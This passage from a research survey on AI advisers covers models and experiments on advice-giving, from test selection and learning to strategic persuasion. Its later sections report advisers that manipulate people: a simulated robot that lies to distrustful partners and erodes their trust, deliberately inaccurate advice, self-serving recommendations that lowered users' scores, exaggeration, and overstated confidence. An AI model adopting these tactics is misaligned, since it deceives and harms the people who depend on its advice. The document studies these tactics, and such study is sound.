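Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model a doctor who predicts a patient's risk of infection from test results. In each round, the adviser recommends a set of tests, up to a fixed number. The doctor always runs the recommended tests but interprets the results in their own way. The true risk is

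y = c + Σ_i a_i x_i,

where x_i is the result of test i, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a_i is the weight that the result deserves. The doctor gives it a weight of h_i instead, and uses c̄ in place of c. If the tests are independent, the doctor's average squared error is

(c − c̄)² + Σ_(tests not run) a_i² + Σ_(tests run) (a_i − h_i)².

Running test i therefore lowers the error by a_i² − (a_i − h_i)². The first term measures how informative the test is, and the second measures how badly the doctor misreads it. If a_i is positive, the test helps only if h_i is between 0 and 2a_i. Above 2a_i, the doctor overreacts so much that they would do better without the result.

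Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests, in which the error without any tests is 0.14.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Effect of running it on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |

For a single patient, the adviser should recommend tests 2 and 3 and leave out the most informative test. Designers of weather apps make a similar choice when they show humidity instead of the dew point. The dew point is a better guide to discomfort, but most people don't know how to read it.

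The doctor gets better at reading a test by using it. After m uses, the squared error in the doctor's weight for that test is φ(m) times its original size, where φ starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Suppose the doctor learns the true weight after a single use. If the adviser recommends all three tests, the error is 0.2525 in the first round and zero after that. If it recommends only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 in the first round and 0.09 in each later round, because the doctor never learns to read test 1. Leaving out test 1 gives a lower total error over two rounds (0.1825, compared with 0.2525), but including it gives a lower total over three (0.2525, compared with 0.2725). If the rounds continue indefinitely, the adviser should include test 1 when γ is above 0.64.

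Noti and colleagues prove that recommending the same set of tests in every round is always among the best plans, so the adviser never needs to start with easy tests and move on to harder ones. Suppose it is worth using test B once more before switching permanently to test A. In the next round, the doctor reads B better than before and A no better, so the case for using B again is at least as strong. The same is true in every later round, so the adviser may as well never switch.

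The proof assumes that the doctor learns each test separately, so practice with B does not help with A. Much real teaching starts with easy material to prepare people for harder material, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Since the set never has to change, the adviser can rank the tests by their long-run value,

a_i²/(1 − γ) − (a_i − h_i)² Σ_t γ^t φ(t),

and recommend those with the highest positive values. The speed of learning affects only the last sum. If each use leaves a share w of the error in the doctor's weight, that sum is 1/(1 − γw²).

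Noti and colleagues apply this to a choice between two tests with true weights of 1 and 0.4. The doctor starts with weights of −0.5 and 0.75, so the weight on the more informative test has the wrong sign. Their formula gives the following thresholds.

| Share of the error left after each use (w) | The more informative test is better if γ is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
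| 0.99 | 0.99 |

In general, the adviser recommends more informative tests when it is more patient or when the doctor learns faster. If γ is close enough to 1, it always recommends the most informative set. If the adviser misjudges how fast the doctor learns, its error in valuing a test is proportional to (a_i − h_i)², so the mistake matters most for tests that the doctor reads badly. The mistake does harm only if it changes which tests the adviser picks.

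In this model, poor recommendations can keep a doctor from learning about a useful test, but no recommendation can make the doctor less skilled, because the doctor never forgets. The doctor also approaches the true weights regardless of the feedback they get, which is optimistic if they rarely find out who was infected. Noti and colleagues do not test the model on people, but they cite Noti and Chen's experiment involving defendants as evidence that people learn from repeated interaction with an algorithm.

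### When people are still discovering what they like

The doctor in that model knows the goal and learns how to reach it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they want. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, and a helper sees the request and decides which option the person gets. Only the person sees the reward. The helper can override the person, so it has more power than an adviser, but it has the same difficulty interpreting the person's choices.

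Someone who knows what they like and occasionally makes a mistake is easy to help. The helper can provide whatever that person has requested most often. The helper's expected total loss then stays finite however long the process lasts.

The same rule, providing whatever the person requests most often, can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose someone's usual lunch is always worth 0.5, and a new dish is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. They try the new dish once and then always ask for whichever has the better average so far. One in five such people has a bad first experience and never asks for the new dish again, which loses them 0.3 per lunch on average. A helper following the rule will keep giving them the usual lunch.

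Chan and colleagues prove that a better rule exists if the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. Under this rule, the helper makes the person try every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise gives them the option they have requested most often. The share of poor choices then falls to zero.

People who learn better alone are not always easier to help. A person using the win-stay-lose-shift strategy repeats their last choice if it was rewarded and otherwise switches at random. They never settle on the best option, because even that one sometimes fails. But if rewards are either 1 or 0, each choice the person requests shows the helper whether the previous one was rewarded, so the helper can plan as well as if it had seen the rewards. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, assisted people with this strategy earned 3.5 less than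 if they had always chosen the best option, compared with 3.2 less for the best strategy without help.

The table shows how much the helper changed total reward over the 50 rounds. In the last column, the helper wrongly assumed that the person already knew their preferences.

| How the simulated person learns | Helper with the right model | Helper that ignores learning |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, or sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
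| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a rule that psychologists use to model human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a helper that ignored the person's learning left them worse off than no help. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss for the almost perfect learner with the right model to the helper's imperfect training. A helper that accounts for learning can also lower the person's reward. One trained for win-stay-lose-shift lowered it by 0.60 for the person in the first row.

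In another version, the helper moves first and either picks an option or leaves the choice to the person. The trained helper first picked options evenly so that the person could sample them. It then watched the person choose for a while, and finally picked the option they seemed to prefer. When it assumed that the person already knew their preferences, it skipped the sampling. An adviser in a similar position should recommend a variety of options early and treat the person's early choices as weak evidence of what they want. But the simulated people used simple strategies, and nobody knows how closely real people resemble them.

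### Tips in a kitchen game

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) measured what real people learn from advice. Participants managed a virtual kitchen and had to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. They decided which workers did the chopping, cooking and plating for each burger.

In the harder of two versions, participants played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, then four more with only the sous-chef and server. The best plan without the chef takes 34 steps and has the server cook two of the burgers. This seems counterintuitive because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger while the sous-chef takes 8, and because participants had just learned to keep the server away from cooking when the chef was there.

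To find a useful tip, the researchers recorded 172 people playing without tips and trained a program to play well. They used the program to estimate the long-run value of every action. For each possible rule, they calculated how much players would gain by following it and otherwise playing as before, which assumes a fixed fallback policy. The tip with the largest estimated gain was "server should cook twice".

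They then assigned 1,011 new participants to four groups, which received different tips for the last four rounds.

| Tip | Where it came from | Played perfectly in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | under 1% |
| Server should cook once | Most popular choice of earlier players | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | Frequent actions in the best plan | under 1% |
| Server should cook twice | Estimated long-run gain | 19% |

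Participants with the last tip needed an average of 37.1 steps in the final round, significantly fewer than each of the other groups. Those without a tip took four rounds to reach the level this group reached in its first round without the chef. In the easier version, where the chef stayed and 1,317 people took part, 35% of those with the program's tip played perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

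The tip about plating is also part of the best plan, but participants who received it did worse than those with no tip. Bastani and colleagues think the participants struggled to fit it into the rest of their play, because plating comes late in the game and cooking is the bottleneck. As in the two-step task, correct advice about one step can make a person do worse if they don't know what to do in the other steps.

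Participants who were told that the server should cook twice also learned parts of the best plan that the tip did not mention. They often had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Participants with no tip or the earlier players' tip did not learn these strategies. The program's tip improved the players' own policy, which supports the assumption that people learn by using advice. However, a single tip leaves most of the game for the player to work out, and an adviser that recommended every move might teach much less. The tip also stayed on the screen, so the experiment does not show how well participants would have played if it had been removed.

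Many participants ignored the tip at first. One participant in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, said that the tip had seemed counterintuitive because the server was slow, and that they tried it only after running into trouble. The share of participants who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds.

In a further experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues tested whether raising acceptance directly would help. They paid some participants to follow the tip in the first two rounds after the chef left. In the final round, when the payments had stopped, this group followed the tip 18% more than people who had received only the tip, but finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Another group was paid and also told that the best players followed the tip. Their acceptance rose by 13%, but they finished only 0.01 steps sooner.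 A model in which the benefit of advice depends only on acceptance would not account for these results, because the benefit also depends on whether the person can adapt the rest of their plan.

### Choosing between accuracy and learning

An adviser can also choose how much of the answer to reveal. Participants in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For each question, a program chose one of four kinds of support: nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

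The researchers treated this as an MDP with the reward

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and λ sets the importance of learning. Suppose a recommendation leads to 80% accuracy now and 50% on the later test, while an explanation alone leads to 70% on both. The explanation is then better if λ is above one third.

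The state included the concept, the participant's earlier performance, whether the AI was right, and whether the participant enjoyed demanding thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*. The program learned one policy for accuracy (λ = 0) and one for learning (λ = 1) from the answers of 142 people who had received randomly chosen support. For people low in need for cognition, the learning policy mostly gave explanations without recommendations.

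The researchers first tested these policies on 316 people. Each person answered six questions without support, then 21 with it, and six more without it. A comparison group always saw a recommendation with an explanation. The AI was right on 15 of the 21 questions.

Participants gave more correct answers under the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation. Those high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with about 71% for the AI alone. But the policy had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given information about when the AI was wrong and could withhold those recommendations. A real adviser would have only an uncertain estimate of when the AI was wrong.

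The results for learning were weaker. Among people low in need for cognition, those with the learning policy did better on the final questions than those with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). People high in need for cognition showed no such difference, and neither group did in a second experiment with 964 people.

The first experiment found no significant difference on the final questions between people who always saw recommendations and those with the learning policy, although the first group should have done worse if seeing the answer prevented learning. The experiment could easily have missed a difference, because each person answered only six final questions after a session of a few minutes, and the results for people low in need for cognition were compatible with a moderate benefit. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people learned from explanations alone but not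 from explanations with recommendations.

The experiment also suggests that people who follow bad advice may still be thinking. Explanations without recommendations led participants to accept more of the AI's mistakes than any other kind of support did, yet the policy that used them most led to better learning in one group. An adviser that treated every accepted mistake as a sign of lost skill could therefore withdraw the kind of support that helps some people learn most.

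## What if the adviser and the person want different things?

A city might design its navigation app to save fuel, while drivers want to get to work quickly. If the app recommends the most economical road every day, drivers learn that its advice makes them late and stop following it. If it always recommends the fastest road, they may trust it, but the city saves no fuel.

Azaria, Gal and colleagues, in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (2015, extending a 2012 conference paper), call this kind of interaction a *choice selection process*. Each round has four steps:

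1. Chance sets the conditions v, such as the traffic on each road, and the adviser observes them.
2. The adviser recommends an action.
3. The person, who may know little or nothing about v, chooses an action a.
4. The person incurs a cost c_person(a,v), and the adviser incurs a different cost c_adviser(a,v).

The adviser tries to minimise its own total discounted cost. Today's traffic has no effect on tomorrow's, so the rounds are connected only through the person's memory of how earlier choices turned out.

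### A person who remembers past costs

In the response rule that Azaria and colleagues use for drivers, the person keeps a remembered cost for each road and another for following the advice. In round t, the remembered cost of an option is

M(option) = Σ_(t'<t) cost(t') / (δ(t − t')).

Here cost(t') is the travel time in round t' if the person took that option, or a default value otherwise, and δ is a constant. Under this rule, called hyperbolic discounting, memories fade quickly at first and slowly later. Yesterday's journey counts twice as much as one from two days ago, but one from ten days ago counts only 10% more than one from eleven days ago.

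The person then makes a softmax choice in which following the advice is an extra option. The chance of taking the recommended road d is

P(d) = [exp(−λM(d)) + exp(−λM(follow))] / [exp(−λM(follow)) + Σ_a exp(−λM(a))],

where λ sets how sharply remembered costs matter. The other roads have only their own term in the numerator. With four roads and no experience, all five options look the same, so the person takes the recommended road 40% of the time. If following the advice has gone worse than every road, by 1 in units of λM, this chance falls to 31%. If it has gone better by 1, the chance rises to 55%.

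In principle, the adviser's problem is an MDP whose state is the current conditions and the whole history. Azaria and colleagues could not solve it exactly because, as in the trust models, there are too many possible histories, and here the travel times also vary continuously. They built one adviser that estimates the effect of each recommendation by simulating possible futures in which it chooses its later recommendations at random.

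Their other adviser doesn't plan ahead in each round. It recommends the action with the lowest value of

(1 − w) c_person(a,v) + w c_adviser(a,v),

after dividing each cost by its average. At w = 0 it serves only the person, and at w = 1 only itself. To choose w, the researchers simulated 10,000 people for each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the value that led to the lowest cost for the adviser. The adviser then uses this w for everyone and needs no record of what a particular person has done.

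### The route-choice study

Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 online workers to choose among four roads for a daily commute. The fastest road took 52 minutes on average and used 8 litres of fuel, while the most economical took 72 minutes and used 4 litres. Participants earned a bonus for short travel times and knew that the adviser's goal was to save fuel.

The hyperbolic rule predicted participants' choices best, though only slightly better than a rule in which memories fade at a constant rate. The hyperbolic rule led to w = 0.58, while a simpler model, in which people usually pick the best option so far and sometimes a random one, led to w = 0.29.

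| Adviser | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Serves only the person (w = 0) | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Weighted, w = 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Weighted, w = 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Serves only itself (w = 1) | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Simulates possible futures | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |

Picking roads at random would match the advice 25% of the time, so participants gave purely self-serving advice little weight. Advice from the adviser with w = 0.58 cut fuel use by 18% compared with no advice and lengthened journeys by less than a minute on average.

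The adviser did not get its best result when acceptance was highest. At w = 0.29, people accepted 70.8% of the advice, but driving the recommended roads used more fuel. Raising w to 0.58 lowered acceptance by 18 percentage points but saved another 0.68 litres per journey. A designer who judged the adviser by acceptance would therefore have made the wrong choice for the city by choosing w = 0.29. That choice would have been right for the drivers, whose journeys were as short as when the adviser served only them.

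The weighted rule helps because the stakes differ from day to day. In one case, the adviser recommended a road that used 4.19 litres and took 18 minutes over one that would have used 3 litres and taken 43 minutes. The next day it recommended a road that used 1.6 litres but took 31 minutes. The driver accepted both times.

Oddly, people accepted more advice at w = 0.29 than when the adviser served only them. Azaria and colleagues suggest that consistently good advice may have seemed too good to be true, but they did not test this.

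### The climate-control study

In a second study, 272 people set the power of a simulated car's climate control, from 1 to 10, for 25 rounds. They saw the heat load, from 1 to 6, and the adviser's recommendation. Their score was twice their comfort minus the power level, where

comfort = 10 / (1 + exp(−(power − heat))).

At a heat load of 3, the best level for the person is 6, which scores 13.1. The adviser's goal was to save energy, so purely self-serving advice was always to choose level 1, which scores only 1.4 at that heat load.

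People could also move part of the way towards the recommended level. In the response rule, levels near the recommendation become more attractive as a person's trust rises. Trust is σ(M(not following) − M(following)), so it rises when following the advice has gone better than ignoring it.

| Adviser | Average power | Person's score | Exact acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 5.20 | 12.29 | – |
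| Serves only the person | 5.20 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Weighted | 3.95 | 11.02 | 34.5% |
| Serves only itself | 4.44 | 11.26 | 19.5% |
| Solves a simplified MDP | 4.36 | 11.65 | 33.8% |

The weighted adviser again did best by its own measure, with 24% less power used than when no advice was given. But people who received its advice scored 10% lower than people who received none, and lower even than people whose advice served only the adviser. They accepted it almost as often as advice designed for their benefit, so their acceptance rate gave little sign that it was harming them.

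This problem was small enough for the researchers to solve as an MDP, but only after they simplified the model of the person and divided remembered costs into 40 ranges. They think the weighted adviser did better because it relied less on an imperfect model of human behaviour.

### When would a rational person follow the advice?

The people in Azaria and colleagues' model judge advice by its past results and don't consider why the adviser recommends something. Economists who study *information design* instead assume that the person knows the adviser's goal and how it chooses recommendations. The person uses this knowledge to work out what each recommendation reveals, and follows it only if the advised action is then the best one for them. The modeller doesn't need to assume an acceptance probability, because acceptance follows from the person's own interests.

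*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this conflict with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The numbers in that example also fit a drug company that supplies advisory software to a doctor. Suppose the drug is right for 30% of patients, and the software can identify them. The doctor wants to make the right decision for each patient, while the company wants a prescription every time. Without advice, the doctor never prescribes the drug and is right 70% of the time.

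If the software recommended the drug only for patients who need it, it would do so for 30 in every 100. The company can sell more by having the software also recommend the drug for 30 of the 70 who don't need it. Half of the recommendations are then correct, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. The doctor prescribes the drug to 60% of patients, despite knowing that only 30% need it and that the company designed the software to sell drugs. The doctor is right for 70% of patients, the same as if they never prescribed the drug, so the advice doesn't help them.

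The general condition is called the *obedience constraint*. For every action a that the adviser might recommend and every alternative a',

Σ_ω μ(ω) π(a|ω) [u(ω,a) − u(ω,a')] ≥ 0.

Here ω is the information the adviser has and the person lacks, μ(ω) is its prior probability, π(a|ω) is the chance that the adviser recommends a given ω, and u is the person's payoff. If π is the chance of recommending the drug to a patient who doesn't need it, the constraint is 0.3 − 0.7π ≥ 0, so π is at most 3/7. If an unnecessary prescription did three times as much harm as a necessary one did good, the limit would be 1/7, and the software could recommend the drug to at most 40% of patients.

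Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the adviser loses nothing by making only recommendations that the person will follow. If the doctor would respond to some message by not prescribing, the software may as well recommend not prescribing. The person then accepts every recommendation, so the conflict of interest limits what the adviser can recommend but doesn't lower the acceptance rate.

In a single decision, such a person can never do worse on average with advice than without it, because they can ignore it. The participants in the climate-control study did worse, so this theory does not describe them.

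The theory also requires the adviser to commit to its rule in advance. If the company could secretly change the software, it would make the software recommend the drug to everyone, and a doctor who expected this would ignore the recommendations. Releasing a fixed version of a model is one way to commit, but the doctor still has to know how often that version recommends the drug unnecessarily.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the example to several yes-or-no questions at once. The person wants to answer as many as possible correctly, and the adviser wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are independent, the person gains nothing from the adviser's best policy, just like the doctor. If they are related, advice about one question also reveals something about the others, which can prevent the adviser from pushing every answer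 to the point where the person is only just willing to comply. The person may then gain, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that advice can close at most half the gap between the person's unaided score and a perfect one. In their best example for the person, which has six questions, advice raises the expected score by 26%.

### Persuasion over many rounds

A ride-hailing company knows where passengers are waiting, but its drivers decide where to go. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) models such cases as a *Markov persuasion process*. Each driver appears once and considers only the immediate payoff, while the company cares about its total payoff over all steps. At each step, everyone sees the state s, such as the number of drivers in each area. The company also sees private information ω, such as current demand, and recommends an action. The driver's action then affects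 the next state.

The company's best achievable value at step h satisfies

V_h(s) = max_π Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_a π(a|s,ω) [ v(s,ω,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,ω,a) V_(h+1)(s') ],

where v is the company's immediate reward and the maximum is over rules π that satisfy the obedience constraint for the current driver. This is the usual equation for an MDP with a restricted set of recommendations. With finitely many states and actions, standard methods solve it efficiently.

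Suppose an area is busy 30% of the time, and a driver should go there only when it is busy. If the payoffs are the same as the doctor's, the company can send drivers there up to 60% of the time. But if each wasted trip leaves a driver in the wrong place, and the company later loses more from this than it gained from the trip, the company does best to send drivers only when the area is busy. Planning ahead makes the company's advice honest here, but with different later payoffs it could make the advice dishonest.

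A company that misjudges the prior probability can lose all its influence. Suppose it plans for 30%, but drivers know that the area is busy only 28% of the time. A recommendation to go there is then right only 48% of the time, so every driver refuses it. Wu and colleagues' learning method avoids this by requiring the advice to satisfy the obedience constraint for every prior that is still plausible. If the plausible range is 25% to 35% and the truth is 30%, the company recommends the area 53% of the time instead of 60%, and drivers keep following its advice. Despite this caution, the method uses optimistic estimates of the value of actions the company has rarely seen.

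*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) models one person who receives advice indefinitely. If the person considers only immediate rewards, an efficient algorithm can find the adviser's best policy. If the person plans ahead, no efficient algorithm can even closely approximate that policy in general, unless P = NP. Planning ahead makes the problem harder because advice in one state changes how attractive every other state is.

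In Gan and colleagues' example, the adviser has useful information in the first of three states and wants the person to reach the third. If the person is short-sighted, the adviser can tell them everything in the first state. The person moves on to the second state and then the third, and the adviser's total is 6. A far-sighted person keeps going back to the first state for more useful advice, so the adviser's total is only 4/3.

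The adviser can respond by making its advice in the first state less informative, or by threatening to stop advising if the person ever disobeys. The threat works better in this example. Under it, the adviser makes only recommendations that would be best for a person who expected no further advice. A far-sighted person has no reason to refuse them either, because refusing would end the advice. The adviser uses silence as a punishment here, whereas in Steyvers and Mayer's model it stays silent to preserve the person's willingness to listen.

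*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) proposes another way around the difficulty. The adviser makes a promise about future rewards with each recommendation, and keeps it.

### Competing advisers

If a doctor can consult software from several drug companies, each company's bias may limit the effect of the others'. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that a person can do as well with several biased advisers as with one that shares the person's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals matches the person's.

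Suppose a disease has two possible drugs, each made by a different company. Each company values the patient's health plus a bonus k if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their goals is the patient's health plus k/2, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Because k/2 is the same for both drugs, it doesn't affect which one is best, so the average matches the doctor's goal.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that any one adviser could lead the doctor to the best decision by revealing all its information. In equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its software, so each does at least as well as it would if its software revealed everything. The weighted average of the companies' results is therefore at least as good as under full information. Since that average matches the doctor's goal, the doctor also does at least as well.

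The result depends on which advisers are competing. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, the average of the two companies' goals would favour either drug over no drug by k/2. With ten companies and ten drugs, this bias would fall to k/10. But if all the advisers wanted the same drug prescribed, adding more of them would not help, because any average of their goals would keep the shared bias.

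Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a person who makes softmax choices and for one who tests all the advisers and then uses only the best. They also checked whether the main condition is realistic, using language models' ratings of films and moral scenarios and the models' answers to opinion polls. A weighted average of many models matched the target ratings or a person's answers better than any single model did, which supports the condition. In simulations where the person uses only the best adviser, competition among biased advisers reliably raised the person's payoff when the condition roughly held. The researchers did not test this with real people.

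*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that users do best when providers can tailor their models to each user. It compares this to markets where sellers can set a different price for each customer, which forces them to compete for every one.

### When the person may consult a personal AI

An adviser may also have to compete with an AI that has no strategy of its own. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, an adviser wants a person's final estimate to be as close as possible to a target r, which may be the truth or the adviser's preference. The person consults a personal AI with probability p, and the adviser can predict the AI's figure, S. The person's final estimate is a weighted average of their initial estimate, the adviser's recommendation and, if they consult it, the AI's figure. The ratio t is the weight on the AI's figure divided by the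 combined weight on the other two.

If the person gives their own initial estimate no weight, the adviser's best recommendation is

r + (r − S) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

The adviser moves its recommendation away from the AI's figure. In the earlier example, the adviser wants a final figure of 100, the AI's figure is 60, and a person who consults it gives that figure and the adviser's recommendation equal weight, so t = 1. The table shows the best recommendation for different values of p.

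| Chance of consulting the AI | Best recommendation | Final figure without the AI | Final figure with the AI | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 108 | 108 | 84 | 160 |
| 67% | 113 | 113 | 87 | 178 |
| 90% | 128 | 128 | 94 | 111 |
| 100% | 140 | – | 100 | 0 |

The error, which comes from not knowing whether the person will consult the AI, is largest when p is about two thirds.

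As trust in the AI grows, the adviser's reason to exaggerate first strengthens and then weakens. If p is 50% and the person gives the AI 90% of the weight, the best recommendation falls from 108 to about 104. At that weight, exaggeration has little effect on people who consult the AI, but it still misleads those who don't.

The person in this model takes the recommendation at face value. Someone who knew the adviser was exaggerating would correct for it, as the doctor with the drug company's software does. The formula is the same whether the adviser exaggerates to bring the person closer to the truth or to serve its own interests.

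The paper also reports an experiment in which 69 people forecast figures such as the number of applications for a city grant. In some rounds, the adviser's recommendation was as far above the correct figure as the personal AI's was below it, or the reverse, so averaging the two would have given the correct figure. Participants' average error was 24.9 with these recommendations and 30.3 with unadjusted ones, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher. The errors did not cancel because people also used their own first forecasts. In an earlier part of the experiment, when people saw both recommendations, they gave about 35% of the weight to their first forecast, 37% to the adviser's recommendation and 28% to the AI's.

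In other rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's figure. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never saw it, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it twice. If everyone had been equally likely to consult it each time, about 17 would never have seen it, 34 would have seen it once and 18 twice. People's habits therefore seem fairly consistent, so an adviser that learned who consults an AI could avoid some of the error that uncertainty causes in the model.

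## When does planning around a person's responses become manipulation?

False advice can lead to the best result even when the adviser fully shares the person's goals. Suppose a person chooses between two options, the adviser knows which is right, and the person accepts 30% of its recommendations. If the person takes the other option whenever they refuse, honest advice leads to the right choice 30% of the time and false advice 70% of the time. If they instead use their own judgement when they refuse, and that judgement is right 60% of the time, honest advice leads to the right choice 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the time and false advice 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time.

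Whether lying is better than honesty therefore depends on what people do when they refuse advice. If they use their own judgement, honest advice is better by exactly the acceptance probability, however good or bad that judgement is. If some of them instead do the opposite of what they were advised, lying can be better. At 30% acceptance, this requires more than 43% of refusals to be of this contrary kind, and at 10% acceptance, more than 11%. Above 50% acceptance, lying is never better in a single decision.

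### A robot that lies to people who distrust it

Guo and colleagues worked out what a simulated robot should recommend at each of 15 buildings, where its partner decides whether to wear protective gear. When the robot assumed that a distrustful partner does the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy was to reverse its recommendations once the chance of acceptance fell below about 50%. A partner who reliably does the opposite is as useful to this robot as one who reliably complies. When trust was near 50%, the robot also had a reason to destroy it, because a failure moved trust twice as far as a success and so made the partner predictable sooner. The robot never lied when it assumed that a distrustful partner decides alone.

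To stop the lying, Guo and colleagues added a bonus whenever the robot's recommendation matched what was in the building, because such matches raise trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first building and shrinks to 0.04 at the last. Under the simulation's penalties for injury and lost time, a robot that is sure of what it has found gains 18 to 20 points at one building by lying to a partner who accepts 30% of its advice, so the bonus outweighs this gain at the start but not at the end. In the simulation, the robot was mostly honest while several buildings remained and lied again at the last one. Bhat and colleagues gave their drone a similar bonus, which fell to zero by the last of its 100 houses.

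The table shows average losses over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Smaller numbers are better.

| What people do when they refuse | Robot assumes they do the opposite | Same assumption, with the bonus | Robot assumes they decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | 768 | 833 | 878 |
| Decide alone | 809 | 763 | 711 |

If people really do the opposite, the bonus makes the result 65 points worse. If they decide alone, a robot that expects them to do the opposite loses 98 points more than an honest one, and the bonus recovers about half of that difference. The lying robot also reduces average trust from 0.33 to 0.22, while the honest one raises it to 0.48. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus makes almost no difference to the losses.

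### Slightly worse advice that more people accept

Other researchers have deliberately given real people inaccurate advice so that they would be more likely to accept it. Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015), in *When Suboptimal Rules*, expected this to help when the best advice seems strange, because a less valuable recommendation can then gain more on average if people accept it more often.

They tested this with a game in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and x times as much to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer above it. Suppose x = 1.6 and the buyer offers 60. If the owner accepts, the company is worth 30 on average to the owner and 48 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Since the owner accepts 60% of the time, the buyer loses 7.2 on average. The best offer is 0 whenever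 x is below 2, and 100 whenever x is above 2. Few people realize this, and without advice, 36% of participants offered 60 or more at x = 1.6.

For x between 1 and 2, the deliberately suboptimal adviser recommended offering 50(x − 1)³, which is 10.8 at x = 1.6. That offer loses only 0.23 on average, so for a buyer who was about to offer 60, it is almost as much of an improvement as offering nothing. If the buyer has a 30% chance of accepting advice to offer nothing, recommending 10.8 is better if it raises the chance of acceptance to just over 31%.

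Elmalech and colleagues recruited 300 people for this game and another, with 50 in each group. The table shows how many offers were within 10 of the best one.

| Value of x | Optimal advice | Suboptimal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Above 2 | 43% | 64% |

Expected profits also differed significantly between the groups, and were highest with suboptimal advice. At x = 1 and x = 3 the two advisers made the same recommendation, but people made better offers with the adviser that was suboptimal at other values of x. Elmalech and colleagues think people trusted this adviser more because its recommendations were more plausible. Participants saw no results until the end, so this trust could only have come from how sensible the advice looked.

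In the other game, participants estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday, which is 86% for a class of 38. The suboptimal adviser shifted its figures towards what people find intuitive, which again made participants' answers more accurate on average. Here the adviser misstated a fact, whereas in the company game it recommended an action.

When Levy and Sarne (2016) tested the one-shot method in repeated play, it led to lower average profits than honest advice or no advice. In their study, *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, 500 people played 25 rounds of a similar game about buying cars worth up to $1,000, this time seeing the result after every round.

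With Levy and Sarne's own gradual method, average profit was 55–71% higher than in the other four groups. The adviser began by recommending $300 when the best offer was $0, and $700 when the best offer was $1,000. Each time the same kind of round came up, it recommended an offer $30 closer to the best one, so it was fully honest after ten rounds of each kind. People adopted 38% of the gradual adviser's recommendations, compared with 25% for the adviser that was honest throughout. They also accepted more of the gradual adviser's recommendations in the last few rounds, when both advisers were recommending the same offers.

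Acceptance did not reliably indicate profit. People adopted 35% of the one-shot method's recommendations. They earned less with this adviser than with the honest one, but were significantly more willing to use it again.

### Overstated confidence

An adviser can also recommend the right option but misstate how sure it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, took the four tasks about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes described earlier, and trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice. They used it to choose α and β in

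stated confidence = σ(α × ln(c/(1 − c)) + β),

where c is the adviser's real confidence in the option it recommends and σ turns any number into a probability. When α = 1 and β = 0, the adviser states its real confidence. When both are 1, it states a confidence of 80% when c is 60%, and never less than 73%. The formula never changes which option the adviser recommends.

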